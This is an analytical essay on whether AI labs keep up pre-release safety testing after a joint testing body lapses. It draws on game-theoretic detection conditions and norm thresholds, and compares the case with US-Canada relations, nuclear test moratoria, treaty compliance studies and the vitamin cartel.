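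After a joint testing body closes, a lab that still runs every test because of its self-image, or because it cares enough about its rivals, doesn't need to know what those rivals are doing. A lab that reasons as a member of a team needs evidence that the others still see themselves as members, and a lab that expects reciprocity needs evidence that they are still cooperating. These last two kinds of lab could go on trusting for a while without new evidence, but a single exposed breach might make them doubt all the tests they hadn't been able to see.

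### How much caring is enough

The detection condition for selfish labs can be extended to labs that care about each other. Suppose that each lab values its own payoff plus α times the other's. The identity weight α is 0 for a selfish lab and 1 for a lab that values both payoffs equally. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3(1 + α) to each lab and mutual defection 1 + α. A lone defector's payoff is still T, because its victim gets 0. The chance of discovery must therefore satisfy

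*q* ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [T − 3(1 + α)]/[2(1 + α)].

With T = 5 and δ = 0.8, selfish labs need a *q* of 0.25. If α is 0.2, mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 and mutual defection 1.2, so the requirement falls to 0.25 × 1.4/2.4, or about 0.146. Private watching, at 0.15, is just enough to meet it, so the lapse would not end cooperation between these two labs as it did between selfish ones.

But a slightly more valuable release would undo this. If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, the required *q* for the same two labs rises to about 0.35, far more than private watching can provide. So a level of mutual concern that keeps two labs cooperating in a quiet year could fail when one of them has a breakthrough.

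Stronger mutual concern doesn't always help, because it makes punishment harder. Suppose A has started to defect. If B defects too, it values the outcome at 1 + α. If B keeps cooperating, it gets nothing itself but values A's payoff at 5α. Once α is above 0.25, B prefers to keep cooperating, and A knows this. This threshold is 1/(T − 1), so it falls to about 0.17 when T is 7. Two labs with α = 0.2 would then care about each other too much to retaliate, so even the joint body's detection rate of 0.6 would not deter them from cheating.

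| Identity weight α | Lowest sufficient *q* if T = 5 | Lowest sufficient *q* if T = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.35, but the threat to retaliate isn't believable |
| 0.3 | 0.11, but the threat to retaliate isn't believable | 0.30, but the threat to retaliate isn't believable |

With T = 5, private watching is enough only if α is between about 0.19 and 0.25. Labs that care less will cheat, and labs that care more can't credibly threaten to stop cooperating. Once α reaches two-thirds, they don't need the threat, because cooperating is better even in a single round. Between 0.25 and two-thirds, the labs could use a different penalty, in which the cheat resumes testing while its victim takes a turn at releasing early. That threat can be believable, but only if both labs accept which of them has to give way. With T = 7, even an α of 1 doesn't make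 cooperating better in a single round, because a lone defection gives the pair 7 in total and mutual cooperation gives only 6.

The numbers are illustrative, but the difficulty with punishment is more general and also affects labs that care about a common goal and not about each other's profits. A lab that tests its models because it fears a disaster would be unlikely to punish a rival by skipping its own tests, since that would leave two untested models instead of one.

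### Peace along an undefended border

The United States and Canada are a leading example of a security community that formed with few joint institutions. Sean Shore's chapter in *Security Communities* covers the years from 1871 to 1940. Before 1871, Britain and the United States had fortified the Canadian border and nearly gone to war over it several times. During the American Civil War, Britain sent 14,000 soldiers to Quebec, and Washington voted $900,000 for border defences.

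Both sides then stopped defending the border, largely for selfish reasons. American soldiers wanted to go home, and American politicians who hoped to annex Canada believed it would eventually choose to join the Union. In 1871 Britain left Canada's day-to-day defence to the new Canadian government, which preferred to build railways and rely on the Royal Navy. It cut defence spending by two-thirds within five years. By the mid-1870s the United States had stopped spending money on its border forts.

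Canada came to trust the United States after disarmament. In 1880 Canada's prime minister, Sir John A. Macdonald, told a closed imperial conference that war with the United States was "in the highest degree improbable". During the First World War, Canada sent nearly half a million troops and almost all its heavy artillery to Europe, leaving itself defenceless against the United States, which stayed neutral until 1917.

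A shared identity developed last. Millions of people had moved and traded across the border and read the same magazines, and during and after the war politicians and scholars in both countries began to describe North America as a peaceful continent, unlike Europe. They often cited the International Joint Commission, which the two countries had created in 1909 to deal with boundary waters. It has decided more than 110 cases, all but four unanimously. But Shore thinks the commission's importance was mainly symbolic, because the undefended border had already ensured that disputes would be settled peacefully.

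An incident in 1935 showed how strong the shared identity had become. In a secret hearing, an American general asked Congress for money to build a disguised air base near the Canadian border, and another said the United States might have to consider striking Canada first if it joined an enemy coalition. When the testimony became public, President Roosevelt rebuked the generals, and the Canadian government and press mostly treated the affair as a joke. States that relied on deterrence alone would have had a reason to rearm. The institutional view's condition for cooperation assumes that there are no false alarms, but a shared identity may help parties keep cooperating when false alarms occur.

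In the other standard example, the Nordic countries, a formal tie did end when Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905. Both countries mobilised troops, but they negotiated a settlement and have not fought since. In 1949 Norway and Denmark joined NATO while Sweden stayed neutral, and the three still didn't treat one another as enemies. However, the 1905 settlement replaced the union with a new formal agreement, which included a demilitarised zone along the border and a commitment to arbitration. The case therefore doesn't show that shared identity was enough to sustain cooperation without a formal agreement.

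North America also had formal agreements. An 1817 agreement limited warships on the Great Lakes, and the Treaty of Washington settled the main Civil War disputes in 1871. More importantly, each side could easily see what the other was doing. Shore quotes the historian Richard Preston's remark that Canadians could read American official publications or go and look at the forts. In the game's terms, *q* was close to 1. A lab can't inspect its rival's unreleased model, so the case is weak evidence on whether trust would survive when the parties can't observe each other's actions.

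A lasting peace also doesn't show that members of a community will make sacrifices for each other. The United States and Canada had little to gain from a war, but they thought they could gain from tariffs. They fought tariff wars during the Depression, while their leaders were praising the undefended border. Adler and Barnett allow for this, since they expect members of a security community to remain rivals in other ways. For a lab, holding back a finished model is much more like a trade concession than a promise not to invade, because it means giving up an expected gain.

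### Whether institutions built the identity

An institutionalist can accept that labs or governments have come to identify with each other, but argue that the joint body produced this feeling and that it will fade once the body closes. Adler and Barnett's own theory partly supports this objection. They say that organisations monitor agreements, bring officials together and spread shared ideas, and can try to create a regional culture. If testers on loan from four labs learned to see each other as colleagues, employees hired after the loans end will not have had that experience.

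The North American case is a partial reply, because trust developed there before the main joint organisation existed. Shore notes that this reverses the order Adler and Barnett propose, in which states first look for ways to cooperate and later demilitarise. He also doubts that other countries could follow the same path, because Canada was a semi-independent colony with a powerful protector and shared much of its culture with the United States.

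A better reply is that an identity may last without whatever created it. Adler and Barnett expect early choices to reinforce themselves as people come to identify with them and benefit from them, and as changing course becomes harder. An identity created by a testing body could then outlast the body, if members passed it on to newcomers faster than members left. Such an identity takes time to form. North Americans had about four decades of undefended border before they began to celebrate it as part of who they were, while the network of national AI institutes is about two years old.

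Stephen Walt, a Realist, doubts that even a well-established shared identity is a sound basis for predictions. In a passage that Adler and Barnett quote, he calls it "a weak reed" because loyalties can change quickly. He adds that family quarrels are often especially bitter. Adler and Barnett agree that the processes that build a community can also destroy it. This is a problem for the theory because if cooperation collapses after formal arrangements lapse, its defenders can always say that the shared identity must have collapsed first.

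Proponents can avoid circular reasoning only by measuring shared identity separately from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Adler and Barnett suggest looking at whether military planners still count a neighbour as a possible enemy, and at how governments talk about outsiders. For AI labs, researchers could look at whether staff make plans that assume a rival is likely to cheat, and whether executives describe rival labs as partners in a common task when they have nothing to gain by it. If a lab scored well on these measures before an agreement lapsed and cheated soon afterwards, that would be evidence against the view.

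### Who could hold such an identity in AI

A company is unlikely to identify with a competitor. Its directors answer to shareholders, who would object if the company gave up profit for a competitor's sake, and competition authorities would be suspicious of two firms that put much weight on each other's earnings. A company could more easily identify with a goal, such as avoiding a disaster, but its investors would still expect a return.

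The network of national institutes includes several old allies whose officials already trust one another, which makes those governments better placed to sustain cooperation through shared identity. The United States and China, whose cooperation matters most, are far from what Deutsch described. Members of his pluralistic communities had compatible core values and responded to each other's needs, and neither government claims that much about the other.

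AI researchers are a more promising group. Many trained in the same university departments, read the same papers and have worked for more than one competing lab. They may fit what the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, calls an epistemic community, a network of experts on whom governments rely when they face a complex technical problem. Such experts explain causes and effects, propose policies and help governments identify their interests. If researchers in rival countries gave their governments the same account of the dangers, each government might continue testing because it had independently concluded that it should.

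Arms control offers a precedent. Adler (1992) traces the ABM Treaty to the ideas of a community of American arms control experts, which the US government used as the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union. He also finds that the community was made up of several factions, united mostly by opposition to the same rivals. AI researchers, who disagree sharply about how dangerous their work is, might therefore not need to agree on everything to have influence. But the experts' ideas led to a treaty only because the US government adopted them, and a later administration withdrew from it.

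Scholars of epistemic communities think these communities keep their influence mainly through the institutions they help create. If that is right, researchers can do less after those institutions close, which is when, on the identity view, they matter most for sustaining cooperation. The evidence is also thin. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complains that most research has looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. That makes it hard to tell why one community kept its influence and another lost it.

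A further obstacle is that researchers usually don't decide when their lab releases a model. Suppose they have an identity weight of 0.6, the executives have 0, and the lab acts on an average in which the researchers count for one-third. The lab's α is then 0.2, which in the example with T = 5 is just enough to keep it cooperating. If the executives reduced the researchers' influence to a quarter, α would fall to 0.15 and private watching would no longer be enough to sustain cooperation, even though nobody's feelings about the rival lab had changed. Researchers can try to increase their influence by threatening to leave or signing open letters. They may also hear from friends at a rival lab that it has cut its testing, which would raise *q* instead of α.

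Shared professional training doesn't prevent rivalry. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies now compete for the same customers and staff. Many researchers also own shares in the lab that employs them, so their temptation to support an early release grows with its value.

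## The view that norms outlast the agreements that stated them

A lab may keep testing after an agreement lapses, even if it cares nothing for its rivals and no contract penalises it for stopping. It may be enough that the lab believes other labs are still testing and that people would think badly of it if it stopped. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her theory of norms on these two kinds of belief in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think people ought to follow it and may punish those who don't (a normative expectation).

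Disapproval can turn the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab gains 2 by defecting alone, into an assurance game. This happens if public criticism, lost customers and resignations outweigh that gain. But if both labs stop testing, neither stands out, and the disapproval may disappear.

People seem to be influenced more by what others do than by what others approve of. In an experiment published in 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao asked people to divide money with a stranger after telling them what earlier participants had done, what those participants thought was right, or both. When the two messages conflicted, people's choices mostly followed what others had done. If AI executives behave similarly, a pledge they all still praise will restrain them very little once they believe their rivals have stopped testing.

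In *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989), James March and Johan Olsen contrast a logic of consequences, in which people choose whatever they expect to turn out best, with a logic of appropriateness, in which they ask what someone in their position does in such a situation. A release manager who has always sent new models to the testers may send the next one without working out what the lab would gain by skipping it. She is acting on her role, which doesn't require any sympathy with the managers of other labs. A lab full of such people would be slow to react when a rival stopped testing. But if the testers' contract lapses, somebody at the lab has to decide whether to sign another, and that decision may force them to weigh the consequences.

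Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink explain how norms spread among states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a rule. Adoption rarely speeds up until about a third of states have accepted the rule, and it also depends on acceptance by critical states, without which the rule could not achieve its purpose. After that, governments adopt the rule partly because they want other governments to regard them as legitimate. Eventually officials take the rule for granted and stop arguing about it.

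The nuclear test ban followed the early part of this course. Truthdig's *The De Facto Nuclear Test Ban Is Under Threat* describes how activists and independence leaders in Kazakhstan forced Moscow to halt its tests, and how American activists and members of Congress then secured a nine-month halt in 1992. President Clinton extended it in 1993, and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) followed in 1996. The treaty had 179 parties by the summer of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). But it can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

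Joint AI testing is at a much earlier stage. The United States, China, Google and Meta, all critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, still have not signed the Paris call.

### Treaty rules that become customary law

The legal version of the claim is that some treaty rules bind states even after the treaty ends. Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises that a treaty rule can become customary and bind states that never joined the treaty. Under Article 43, states keep any duty they would have under international law anyway, even if the treaty ends or they withdraw from it.

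The International Court of Justice relied on the independence of customary law from treaties in its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's case over American support for armed rebels. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction with a reservation about multilateral treaties, so the court could not apply the UN Charter. It instead ruled against the United States under the customary ban on the use of force.

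The United States has followed parts of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, although it decided in 1982 not to sign and has never joined. In *Why States Follow the Rules*, Kreps and Arend (2006) recount that President Reagan announced in 1983 that the country would still abide by the provisions on traditional uses of the ocean, including navigation and overflight, toward states that did the same. He rejected the provisions on deep seabed mining, which he didn't consider customary law. Kreps and Arend conclude that adherence to a treaty is a matter of degree, and that a state can adhere to parts of one it has refused to sign.

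This only modestly supports the idea that norms outlast an agreement. The convention didn't lapse, and its other members kept its institutions running. The United States also accepted rules that suited a country with a large navy and rejected rules that would have restricted its mining companies, so it might have made the same choices with no regard for the norm.

AI rules would not easily become customary law. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that a treaty rule can become customary fairly quickly, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states that the rule especially affects. A cap on training that China or the United States ignored would fail this test. The court also required the rule to be general enough to form the basis of law for all states. A duty to warn other states about a dangerous accident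 might qualify, but a computing cap that experts revise every year probably wouldn't.

Custom of this kind applies to states, not companies. The nearest equivalent for labs is in American negligence law, where courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence. If most labs kept testing after a pledge lapsed, a lab that stopped could find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

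### How many labs can leave

A norm's survival also depends on how many others must comply for each member to keep complying. Suppose five labs are testing their models when their joint body closes. Each lab has a threshold, the smallest number of other labs that must be testing for it to continue. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. While all five are testing, each lab sees four others testing, so no lab has a reason to stop.

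Now the lab with a threshold of 0 stops testing, perhaps because a new owner wants faster releases. The remaining four each see three others testing, which isn't enough for the lab with a threshold of 4, so it stops. The remaining three each see two others, so the lab with a threshold of 3 stops. The lab with a threshold of 2 then sees only one other and stops too. The last lab, with a threshold of 1, sees no others and stops. All five have stopped, although only the first changed its mind about testing.

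With thresholds of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the same exit doesn't lead any other lab to stop testing. The four remaining labs each see three others testing, and none needs more than two. Any two labs could leave this group and the other three would continue.

It also matters which lab leaves. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 4, if the lab with a threshold of 4 leaves, the other four carry on, since none of them needs more than three others. The lab that complains most about its rivals' failures may therefore be the one whose departure does the least harm. Losing the most committed lab, with a threshold of 0, is more dangerous because the other four would then drop out one after another.

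A group's average commitment is a poor guide to whether its testing will last or could restart. Five labs that all have a threshold of 2 have the same average as the group that collapsed, but they could lose any two members and the rest would keep testing. They would have more trouble restarting, however. If all five stopped, one lab's return would not bring back the others, so three would have to return together. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 4, the most committed lab could restart testing alone, and the others would follow one at a time. A formal agreement is therefore most useful to labs that are willing to test but unwilling to go first.

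These thresholds apply to what labs believe about each other. A lab with a threshold of 2 will stop testing if it can confirm that only one rival is testing and assumes the others have stopped, even if all of them are still testing. Closing a joint body could cause a collapse in this way even if no lab had broken the norm.

### How norms fail

Researchers disagree about whether norms often disappear. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) study why some challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it. In a 2012 article, they argued that a norm begins to break down when somebody violates it without punishment and others copy the violation. Their examples of norms that had broken down this way included the ban on unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning.

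Panke and Petersohn also find, from six cases, that states challenge a norm by breaking it when the norm is not part of an international negotiating system. This is a reason to worry about a testing body closing. A lab that thinks a test for biological weapons is badly designed can ask the body to change it, but once the body closes, its easiest way to object is to skip the test.

Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz reply in *Why norms rarely die* (2022) that the submarine norm and several others that scholars have declared dead are still alive. They argue that compliance rises and falls, and that states reinterpret norms, add exceptions or extend them to new kinds of behaviour. They are probably right that one wave of violations doesn't prove a norm is dead, but a norm that survives in this sense may not be much use. If labs still agreed that everyone should test dangerous models, but each made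 an exception for its own latest release, those models would go untested even though the norm had survived.

The subject of a dispute may matter more than how heated it is. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish arguments over a norm's application from arguments over its validity. People who argue about application accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires, and their arguments can strengthen the norm by making it clearer. Arguments about validity, over whether anyone should follow the norm at all, are more likely to weaken it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann illustrate the distinction with the responsibility to protect, under which states should act to prevent mass atrocities, and the ban on commercial whaling. Japan rejected the whaling ban itself, and in 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial hunting.

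A lab disputes a norm's application when it argues about whether a small update counts as a new model, and its validity when it claims pre-release testing is a waste of time. This distinction is less helpful when a lab agrees with the norm but accuses its rivals of secretly breaking it. That dispute is about facts, and on Bicchieri's account it can be just as damaging, because it removes the belief that others comply.

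### Two pauses in nuclear testing

Governments have twice paused nuclear testing without a comprehensive ban in force. The first pause began in November 1958, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a test ban. All three stopped testing under separate declarations. They never agreed on how to check for underground tests, and in December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and set off a bomb on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* remarks on the "alacrity" with which testing resumed.

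The present moratorium has lasted far longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and China and France in 1996. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) notes that these states and Britain have all had declared moratoria since they signed the CTBT in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the five resumed testing in response.

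The American moratorium on nuclear testing is a small example of a practice that continued for decades after the law stopped requiring it. The act of Congress that began the moratorium in 1992 barred tests after September 1996 unless another state carried one out. India's tests in May 1998 met that condition, so the legal bar lapsed. The Senate then rejected the CTBT in October 1999. Yet every later president has said that the United States would continue to observe its moratorium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

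| | Pause of 1958–61 | Moratorium since the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| States that stopped | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Those three (Russia succeeding the Soviet Union), China and France; later India and Pakistan |
| Basis | Separate declarations during talks | Separate declarations and a treaty not in force |
| Monitoring | No agreed international system | International network; no on-site inspections |
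| Length | Under three years | Thirty years for the first five together |
| Outcome | Soviet Union resumed openly, then the United States | No confirmed test by any state since September 2017 |

### Where the moratorium stands in late 2026

According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), researchers judge a norm's strength by its legal standing, by compliance and by what states say about it. The moratorium looks strong on compliance. No state is openly violating the CTBT, according to *The CTBT at 30*, an October 2026 speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association.

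The legal position is weaker. *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* argues that all signatories must respect the treaty's central purpose. The Vienna Convention imposes this kind of duty on signatories, but only until they make clear that they don't intend to become parties. President Trump's first administration said that it would not seek ratification. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains that Russia revoked its ratification to match the American position. Customary law is a doubtful substitute, because governments call their moratoria voluntary, which suggests that they don't think the law requires them to refrain from testing.

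Government statements have become more worrying. In October 2025 President Trump threatened to resume American nuclear tests "on an equal basis". Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*, reports that American officials have since accused China of a nuclear test in June 2020 with a force equal to 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of that of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, plans to carry out Trump's directive before the end of 2028, although it has reaffirmed that it has no technical need for nuclear explosions. The government has not explained what kind of test Trump means.

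ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026) reports that the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov called in November for nuclear states to observe their moratoria strictly, but said Russia would have to take "proportional" countermeasures if anyone tested. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the test ban treaty's monitoring, expects other states to respond to a test too. In Lederer (2026), *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, he predicts that one test would start a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped". On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it.

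Other states' disapproval depends partly on whom they would have to criticise. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, reports that the European Union pressed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to express regret that Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty, but non-aligned states were reluctant to single Russia out. The centre also expected those states not to criticise China based on American claims. The non-aligned states did express deep concern about statements and preparations that pointed to new tests. A government considering a test could expect general criticism but might hope that its friends would keep quiet.

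The accusation against China is mostly a dispute about the facts and how the norm applies. The Deep Cuts Commission, the arms control group that published Rusten's brief, wants the United States, Russia and China to explain how each understands its moratorium and to show that they observe a zero-yield standard, which rules out even very small nuclear explosions. But Kimball quotes an American official who hoped for a discussion of "responsible nuclear testing behavior". That wording suggests some tests could be acceptable, which comes closer to questioning the norm's validity.

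### Why one pause broke and the other has held

Better monitoring can't be the whole explanation, though it is the most obvious difference between the two pauses. The Soviet Union announced in 1961 that it would test, so other states knew without monitoring. Monitoring can deter secret cheating, but it doesn't stop a state willing to break the norm openly.

Monitoring can still protect a norm against suspicion. The CTBT's network, which is planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, is already collecting data on vibrations in the ground, air and water, as Floyd explains in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In November, three years after Russia revoked its ratification, Russian experts joined others from more than 60 countries to practise on-site inspections in Namibia. But real inspections can begin only when the treaty is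 in force, and without them the network may miss very small explosions or be unable to tell them from other events. The current dispute is about possible explosions of this size. NNSA (2026) describes a chemical explosion that the agency set off in Nevada in September to improve detection of small nuclear tests.

Having 179 parties to the CTBT does little to protect the testing moratorium, because the restraint of most of them has no bearing on whether Russia tests. The United States, Russia and China mainly watch each other. If each continues only as long as the other two do (a threshold of 2), the exit of any one ends the moratorium among them. This would also explain why North Korea's tests didn't break it. In 1961 only the United States and the Soviet Union mattered, and either one's exit was enough to make the other leave.

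Thirty years of practice may have made restraint more normal for officials and weapons scientists, who have learned to maintain warheads without exploding them. The 1958–1961 moratorium was too short for that adjustment. However, other factors have also helped sustain the current moratorium, so it is hard to know how much habit adds. Trump's threat also shows that a president may not share the habits of the people who maintain the weapons.

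The major powers may simply have had less reason to test. The United States has carried out more than 1,030 tests and learned a great deal from them. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports specialists' warnings that if it resumed, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. We would therefore expect American restraint whether or not Washington cared about the norm. China's restraint is harder to explain this way, because it has tested far less and might learn more from resuming. But it could also fear that a Chinese test would free the United States to resume. New START has expired, as the Stimson Center discusses in *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race*, so the moratorium is one of the few remaining restraints on all three arsenals.

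AI labs that kept testing after an agreement lapsed would have a shorter habit of compliance than the nuclear powers and no equivalent of the seismic network that detects nuclear tests. They would also have more reason to break the norm, because a new model can bring in revenue within weeks, while the nuclear powers already have weapons that work. A long list of signatories would do little to protect the norm if each leading lab watched only two or three rivals. If OpenAI stopped testing, Anthropic would learn little about its competitive position from a dozen smaller companies still keeping their promises.

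## The view that interests decide and the rest follows

Realists can explain the nuclear testing moratorium without mentioning norms, since the major nuclear powers have had little to gain by testing. On this view, if parties keep cooperating after an agreement lapses, that shows only that cooperation still serves their interests.

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), argues that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. The strongest states create them for their own purposes and ignore them when those purposes change. If a joint testing body closed and labs then tested less, he would expect both to have happened because someone powerful no longer wanted the tests.

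### Gains relative to a rival

Mearsheimer mainly objects that Keohane's theory neglects relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if a rival would benefit more, because the rival could later use its extra gains against it. Chatham House, a research institute in London, similarly describes the race between the United States and China for superintelligence as a contest for an advantage that the loser could not match.

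The earlier formula for labs that care about each other also covers this case when the identity weight α is negative, meaning that a lab counts part of its rival's gain as its own loss. With T = 5 and δ = 0.8, the required chance of discovery rises from 0.25 for a selfish lab to 0.41 at α = −0.2 and 0.88 at α = −0.5. The joint body's detection rate of 0.6 is enough to sustain cooperation only if α is above about −0.36. Mearsheimer is right that the body makes no difference when the rivalry is stronger than that, but it still determines whether milder rivals cooperate.

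Chatham House sees little reason for either leading power to accept enforceable limits. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to, and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 fit this account, since talking requires neither enforceable limits nor inspections. Chatham House expects durable rules only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination.

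### Treaties that require little

Most states comply with most of their treaties. Some scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that states rarely cheat deliberately and that enforcement is at most a minor reason for this. They blamed breaches mainly on vague wording, weak administrations and economic change, and recommended consultation and technical help.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom object that governments choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so this doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

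Downs and his colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent unless they agree on a cut. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain one larger than about 37 per cent.

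If the treaty lapsed, two states could move from one end of that range to the other. Suppose a state that cheated could expect permanent retaliation under the treaty but only two periods of it afterwards. The largest cut the states could sustain would then fall from 37 per cent to around 5 per cent. They would still be cooperating, but only on a cut that took little effort to enforce.

Several well-known treaties look shallow by this measure. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. SALT II allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. If Downs and colleagues are right about SALT, the superpowers' decision to keep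 observing its limits after they expired is weaker evidence for norms than it seems.

START is harder for them to explain because it cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, with no provisions for enforcement. They reply that the cuts look deep only compared with what the Soviet Union would have built, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. That may be true of START, but the same argument could make almost any treaty look shallow in hindsight, because nobody can observe what the parties would have done without it.

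They think deep cooperation is possible if enforcement grows with it, so their argument doesn't support Mearsheimer's stronger claim that institutions have no effect. Their example is world trade. Under GATT, a government accused of a violation could block retaliation. When members agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers and set up the World Trade Organization, they made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member opposed it.

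On this argument, an AI company that already had internal controls and a safety team gives up little by keeping them under the White House Accord, and will probably keep them even if everyone forgets the Accord. A promise to hold back a finished model would require the company to give up much more, so this argument, like the institutional one, predicts that the promise would fail early.

### Who signs in the first place

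To find out whether a commitment changes behaviour, researchers need to know how the signatories would have behaved if they hadn't signed. The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about this over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. It can't formally withdraw the promise, but the Fund doesn't directly reward governments for accepting or punish them for refusing.

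In a 2000 article, Simmons compared signatories with other members, controlling for the economic and political differences she could measure. She found signatories up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions. She attributed this to reputation, arguing that governments sign to reassure investors and lose credibility if they then break their word.

Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reanalysed Simmons's data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before they signed. With other measured factors held constant, their behaviour in those four years was indistinguishable from that of existing signatories.

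The pattern arises partly because Fund officials usually encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Governments also differ in ways that cannot be measured directly, such as their commitment to open markets, and a more committed government is more likely both to sign and to comply. Von Stein therefore built a statistical model that accounts for unmeasured influences on both decisions. In this model, the legal commitment seemed to have little effect of its own, so she describes Article VIII as screening countries more than constraining them.

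Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both select governments that are inclined to comply and hold them to their commitments when they are tempted to break them. They also criticised von Stein's method for making strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, and argued that selection explains little of the gap between her results and Simmons's.

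The treaty may itself have caused the drop in restrictions before signing, if governments removed them to qualify for Article VIII. A lab might similarly improve its testing to qualify for a joint testing body. Von Stein has shown that comparing signatories with non-signatories overstates the effect of a promise, but it is less certain that the promise has almost no effect.

Selection effects can mislead observers about why cooperation continues or stops after an agreement lapses. If only careful labs join a testing scheme, they will probably keep testing after it closes, and observers may credit a norm or a shared identity for what the labs would have done anyway. But members often let an agreement lapse because they have already lost interest in it. If they then stop testing, observers may blame the lapse for a decline that would have happened without it.

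### Vitamin prices after the cartel

Price-fixing companies offer a cleaner case, because an outside authority ends their agreement while they still want to cooperate. In May 1999 the US Department of Justice charged Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF with fixing vitamin prices together with the other major manufacturers. The companies had divided up the market and met to monitor and enforce their agreements. Connor (2006), in *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy*, counts 16 interrelated cartels. On average they raised American prices by 44 per cent in the 1990s, according to *Effects of the Vitamins Cartels*, a chapter of Connor's book on global price fixing.

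Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons for Competition Policy from the Vitamins Cartel*, compared prices after the guilty pleas in markets with different numbers of conspirators. Prices soon returned to their level before the conspiracy or fell below it in markets with three or four conspirators, but continued as if the conspiracy had never stopped in markets with two. Connor's chapter reports no sign of prices weakening three years after the meetings ended for beta carotene and the other carotenoids, which only Roche and BASF supplied. It puts the price decline in the other vitamins at 12 to 36 months.

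The detection condition shows why numbers matter. Suppose that *n* equal manufacturers share a market at a high price. One that cuts its price slightly takes all the profit until the others find out, after which a price war leaves everyone with none. The gain from cheating is then *n* − 1 times the profit that a manufacturer earns by cooperating in one period, so cooperation holds if

*q* ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × (*n* − 1).

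| Manufacturers in the cartel | Lowest sufficient *q* if δ = 0.8 | Prices after the cartel ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | No sign of decline after three years |
| 3 | 0.50 | Back to the earlier level or lower |
| 4 | 0.75 | Back to the earlier level or lower |

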